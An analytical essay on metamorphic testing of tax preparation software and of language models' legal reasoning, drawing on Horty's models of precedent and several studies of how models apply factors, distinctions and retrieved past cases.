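Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, compared pairs of invented taxpayers to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program that calculates US federal income tax. This is metamorphic testing, the software engineers' counterpart of a consistency test. Tax experts would have needed a long time to work out the right tax for every invented person. Instead, they helped the researchers to draw up 16 relations from official instructions for the tax year 2020, including these three:

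- A person who is blind, or aged 65 or over, does at least as well as an otherwise identical person who is sighted, or younger.
- A married couple with a joint income above $56,844 gets the same result whether or not it claims the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, because it earns too much to qualify.
- Medical costs of up to 7.5% of income make no difference to people who list their deductible expenses one by one.

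The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver passed every test. The 2020 version broke the second relation on all of the roughly 18,000 pairs, because it let couples claim the credit whatever they earned. It also allowed the credit for most married people who filed separately, whom the law excluded that year. Two other relations failed only rarely, when the refund was close to zero, which the researchers attribute to rounding.

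In these tests the user enters the amount of the credit, so the program arguably only has to do the sums. Users can still be penalised for a mistaken entry, because the US Tax Court has held that even accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against penalties.

Nobody had corrected the program, but the 2021 version passed the test on married people who file separately because the law had changed to let them claim the credit. A tester who kept using the 2020 relation would have reported thousands of correct results as violations.

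### When turning 65 costs money

The first of the three relations does not hold for everyone, though it looks obvious. In 2020, workers without children could claim the earned income credit only if they were aged 25 to 64. Suppose Ann, 64, and Beth, 65, are both single and childless and earn the same wage, with no other income.

| Wages of each | Ann, 64 | Beth, 65 | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
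| $8,000 | Receives $538 | Owes nothing | Ann, by $538 |
| $12,000 | Receives about $290 | Owes nothing | Ann, by about $290 |
| $40,000 | Owes about $3,115 | Owes about $2,917 | Beth, by about $198 |

At $40,000 neither woman qualifies for the credit, but Beth's age gives her an extra deduction of $1,650, which saves her $198 at a 12% tax rate. At $8,000 neither earns enough to owe income tax, so the extra deduction saves Beth nothing, and she is too old for the credit. Above $8,790 the credit shrinks as wages rise (a phase-out), but Ann remains better off than Beth until they each earn about $13,900.

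Yet OpenTaxSolver passed more than 36,000 tests of this relation. The user enters the credit as a number, so the tests changed the taxpayer's age but not the credit, as if Beth could claim Ann's $538. The relation is valid for a program that receives the credit this way. If a tester described the two women in words and asked a language model what each would owe, the model would have to work out the credit itself, and its correct answers about low earners would count as violations.

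Some relations need four tax returns to cope with a phase-out. In 2020, married couples with incomes up to $160,000 could claim the full education credit, which then shrank to nothing at $180,000. An extra $1,000 of credit should therefore be worth at least as much to a couple on $150,000 as to a couple on $170,000, who would keep about half of it. Comparing the two couples' tax directly would not test this, because they also pay different amounts on their incomes. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues instead calculate each couple's refund with and without the extra credit, and compare the two differences:

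$$F(x) - F(y) \;\geq\; F(x') - F(y')$$

Here $F$ is the refund, $x$ and $y$ are the lower-income couple with and without the extra credit, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the higher-income couple. The program passed this test in all four years.

### Language models that write tax software

Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, had language models write tax programs from official documents, and looked for errors that a comparison of two taxpayers would miss. A single person with $20,000 of taxable income owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, or $2,168 in total. A faulty program that taxes all income at 12% would give $2,400, but it would still pass a test that checks that tax never falls as income rises.

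They address this by comparing how fast the tax rises at different incomes. But the relation they print compares two rates of increase inside the 12% bracket and requires them to differ by less than 12 percentage points. The faulty program also passes this test, because both of its rates are 12%. A comparison across the $11,600 bracket boundary exposes the fault, since the tax should rise by 10 cents per extra dollar below the boundary and by 12 cents above it. Their system also generates tests of this kind.

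The system is a team of model agents that interpret the documents, write the code and test it. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it reached a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tax rules, compared with 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. Language models also infer the relations from the tax documents, so a model that misreads a rule may put the same mistake into both the program and the test, and the program will then pass. The models tested are long out of date, but better ones won't necessarily remove this weakness. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) considers using models for the yearly updates, again with metamorphic relations to state what the law requires. In those updates, an out-of-date relation would be as harmful as out-of-date code.

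Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trace their relations to *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions in similar cases. That seems to be the wrong source, because an income limit of $56,844 comes from tax rules, not from a court ruling. But past decisions can also determine how two cases must relate.

### The crocodile and the assistance dog

If an airline may refuse to carry a crocodile in a cage, it may certainly refuse a loose one. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. By the same reasoning, a party that won despite some weaknesses must win again in a new case with the same strengths and fewer weaknesses.

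The philosopher John Horty built formal models of precedent on this idea. These models describe a case as a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates them with a passenger who sues an airline for discrimination after it refuses to carry his pet crocodile. The animal was in a cage or on a leash, which favours the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. To show how Horty's two main models differ, we add that the passenger gave no notice, which also favours the airline. The court rules for the airline and gives the risk as its reason.

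In Horty's *reason model*, this ruling shows that the risk outweighs the restraint. More generally, let $X$ be the factors in a precedent $c$, and let $R$ be the winner's factors that the court gave as its reason. If $U$ is a set of factors for the loser and $V$ a set for the winner, the precedent ranks $V$ above $U$ when

$$U \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad R \subseteq V$$

A later court may decide a new case either way, as long as its ruling doesn't reverse a ranking that the precedents established. If only one outcome meets this condition, the court must reach it. The stricter *result model* leaves out the precedent court's stated reason and forces an outcome only when the new case has all of the winner's factors from the precedent and no new factors for the loser.

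| New case | For the passenger | For the airline | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose crocodile, no notice | Nothing | Risk, no notice | Airline must win | Airline must win |
| Caged parrot, notice given | Restrained | Risk | Open | Airline must win |
| Leashed assistance dog, no notice | Restrained, assistance animal | Risk, no notice | Open | Open |

In the parrot case, the only reason the court could give for ruling in the passenger's favour is that the bird was in a cage. That would rank restraint above risk, but the crocodile case ranks risk above restraint, so the airline must win under the reason model. Under the result model the case is open, because the parrot's owner gave notice, which makes the airline's position weaker than it was in the crocodile case.

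The passenger with the dog can rely on a new fact, the need for an assistance animal. A court could rule that this need outweighs the risk and the lack of notice without contradicting the crocodile case. Lawyers call relying on a new fact in this way *distinguishing* the precedent. A ruling for the airline would also be consistent with the crocodile case.

Prakken proves in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that a tester can find the forced cases without working through the rankings, provided the precedents don't conflict. The tester looks for a precedent whose stated reason is fully present in the new case, and checks that the new case has no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked. The test for the result model is the same, except that the new case must contain all of the precedent's factors for the winning side, not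 just those in the stated reason.

### Which flips break the rules

Suppose a model rules for the airline in the crocodile case and for the passenger in the dog case. This change is permitted because the dog is an assistance animal and the crocodile was not. Ruling for the passenger with the loose crocodile would be an error under both of Horty's models of precedent. Ruling for the parrot's owner would be an error only under the reason model, so a tester has to say which of the two the test assumes.

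The models of precedent also restrict how open cases can be answered. Suppose a language model rules for the passenger with the dog, but rules for the airline after the tester changes one fact so that the passenger did give notice. The change removes a factor in the airline's favour, so it can't help the airline. The first ruling implies that the passenger's reason outweighs the risk, while the second implies that the risk outweighs everything on the passenger's side. A court could give either ruling alone, but it would contradict itself by giving both. The same is true of opposite rulings on two differently worded versions of the dog case.

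Fluri and colleagues' bail test depended on one premise about criminal records, and here the tester needs a similar premise about each factor. If lawyers agree on which side each factor favours, the tester can generate thousands of valid pairs by adding or removing factors, without asking who should win any of the cases.

### How language models handle precedents

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on invented trade secret disputes. Each problem listed four factors for a precedent and four for a new case, and a program worked out the right answers from fixed rules. In the easiest task, the models had to find every distinction, meaning a factor favouring the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, or one favouring the loser that only the new case has. All six did this perfectly. Under the result model, a precedent forces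 the outcome of a new case when there are no distinctions between them, so these models could apparently recognise forced cases when given the factors.

The models did much worse at finding the *significant* distinctions, those that nobody can explain away by pointing to another factor with the same legal purpose. The five models that reasoned step by step found exactly the right set in only 11% to 34% of problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine several steps of legal reasoning.

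That may be true, but the drop is suspiciously large. When GPT-5 analysed one distinction at a time, it was right in 92% of cases. With four factors on each list, there can be at most eight distinctions. If its errors were independent and the distinctions no harder, it should have got the whole set right at least $0.92^8 \approx 51\%$ of the time. The instructions for the full task may have allowed a different interpretation from the one the program implements. Giving the same problems to lawyers would help to show whether they did.

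*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 65 refund, warranty and similar requests, using paraphrased policies from nine real companies and agencies. In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model three similar past cases, either weaker or stronger than the request, and switched the recorded decisions.

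Yao and colleagues' conditions fit *a fortiori* reasoning well, although they did not design this as a test of it. If a company has approved a weaker request, it should approve this one too, and if it has denied a stronger request, it should deny this one. An earlier approval of a stronger request, or denial of a weaker one, does not determine the decision.

| Past cases shown | Recorded decision | What binding precedents would require | Requests DeepSeek approved |
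|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Approved | Approval | 76.7% |
| Weaker | Denied | Nothing | 32.1% |
| Stronger | Approved | Nothing | 40.0% |
| Stronger | Denied | Denial | 6.4% |

Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests. Its decisions moved in the required direction in both forced conditions, but they also moved in the two conditions where precedent gave it no reason to change. The match with Horty's models is only approximate, because some of the past cases depended on a different rule in the policy, so "weaker" and "stronger" don't always mean fewer or more of the same factors.

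Yao and colleagues treat the influence of recorded decisions as a risk, because the models were instructed to apply the written policy and a recorded decision may be wrong. The same change of answer can be a fault in one setting and required in another, since a refund desk would want the model to ignore a mistaken approval, whereas a lower court usually has to follow a binding precedent even if it thinks the precedent is mistaken. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no tendency to follow the recorded decisions, but this doesn't show whether they would follow binding ones if instructed to.

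Removing the recorded decisions gives a clearer test, because a case without an outcome can't be a precedent. Even then, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 percentage points lower when they saw stronger cases than when they saw weaker ones. A complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water apparently seems minor beside one about a stay with no water at all. A court could accidentally cause the same effect if its software displayed similar pending cases beside the one the judge was deciding.

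### Who decides what the factors are?

Horty's models start from a list of factors, which somebody has to extract from the narrative in a court file. For example, they have to decide whether a well-trained dog is a "safety or hygiene risk". If it isn't, the crocodile case has no bearing on it. Lawyers may disagree about this as much as they disagree about who should win. The two human rights specialists who marked the important facts in Strasbourg cases agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

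*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reports much better agreement on a standard list of 26 trade-secret factors. People and language models agreed on 217 of 220 short passages. But a language model had written each passage to express a particular factor or none, and a simple program using only words and word pairs could also tell the factors apart almost perfectly. Real judgments mix several factors and describe them less plainly.

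The list also shows how easily a paraphrase can add a factor. One factor favours the defendant if a competitor *could* work out the secret by taking the product apart, and a separate one applies if the defendant did so. Rewording "could be worked out" as "was worked out" gives the defendant a new argument and may turn a forced case into an open one.

A factor can also favour opposite outcomes depending on which other factors are present. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier researchers about someone who won't go jogging in the rain or in the heat, but might go when rain cools a hot day. Horty's result model would wrongly count rain and heat together as an even stronger reason to stay at home. In the tax example, Beth's age similarly helps her at one income and costs her money at another.

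### What courts do with old cases

Courts can also change what a precedent stands for. Mullins describes judges who avoid a precedent by treating some fact of the old case as essential, although the earlier court never mentioned it in its reasons. A judge who wanted to rule for the parrot's owner could say that the crocodile case depended on the lack of notice. If judges may do this without limit, the stated reasons no longer constrain them, and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. Mullins thinks such reinterpretation is better understood as a restricted form of overruling, which needs its own justification. A tester can most safely count a decision as a violation when it breaks both models.

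Some precedents conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one trade-secret case but loses a second that is stronger for the plaintiff. A third case can then resemble both so closely that one precedent forces a win and the other a loss. Lawyers would ask which court decided each case and when, since a later or higher court may have overruled the other decision. A tester who leaves out dates and courts may count a correct answer as a violation.

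Even where the precedents are clear and consistent, they settle few of the possible disputes. The 26 trade-secret factors divide evenly, with 13 for each side. A precedent with two factors for the winner and two for the loser forces the outcome, under the result model, for

$$\frac{2^{11} \times 2^{2}}{2^{26}} = \frac{1}{8{,}192}$$

of all the possible combinations. Many of those combinations would never occur, and a large body of precedents covers far more than one case does. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that in data from COMPAS, the risk-scoring software, a fairly small number of cases forced the outcomes of almost all the others. But those were routine scores for everyone in the data, whereas people who know that a precedent settles their dispute have little reason to pay for a trial. Written rules leave similar gaps. When three people examined 40 of Yao's borderline requests, they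 found that the policy did not directly decide the answer in 35.
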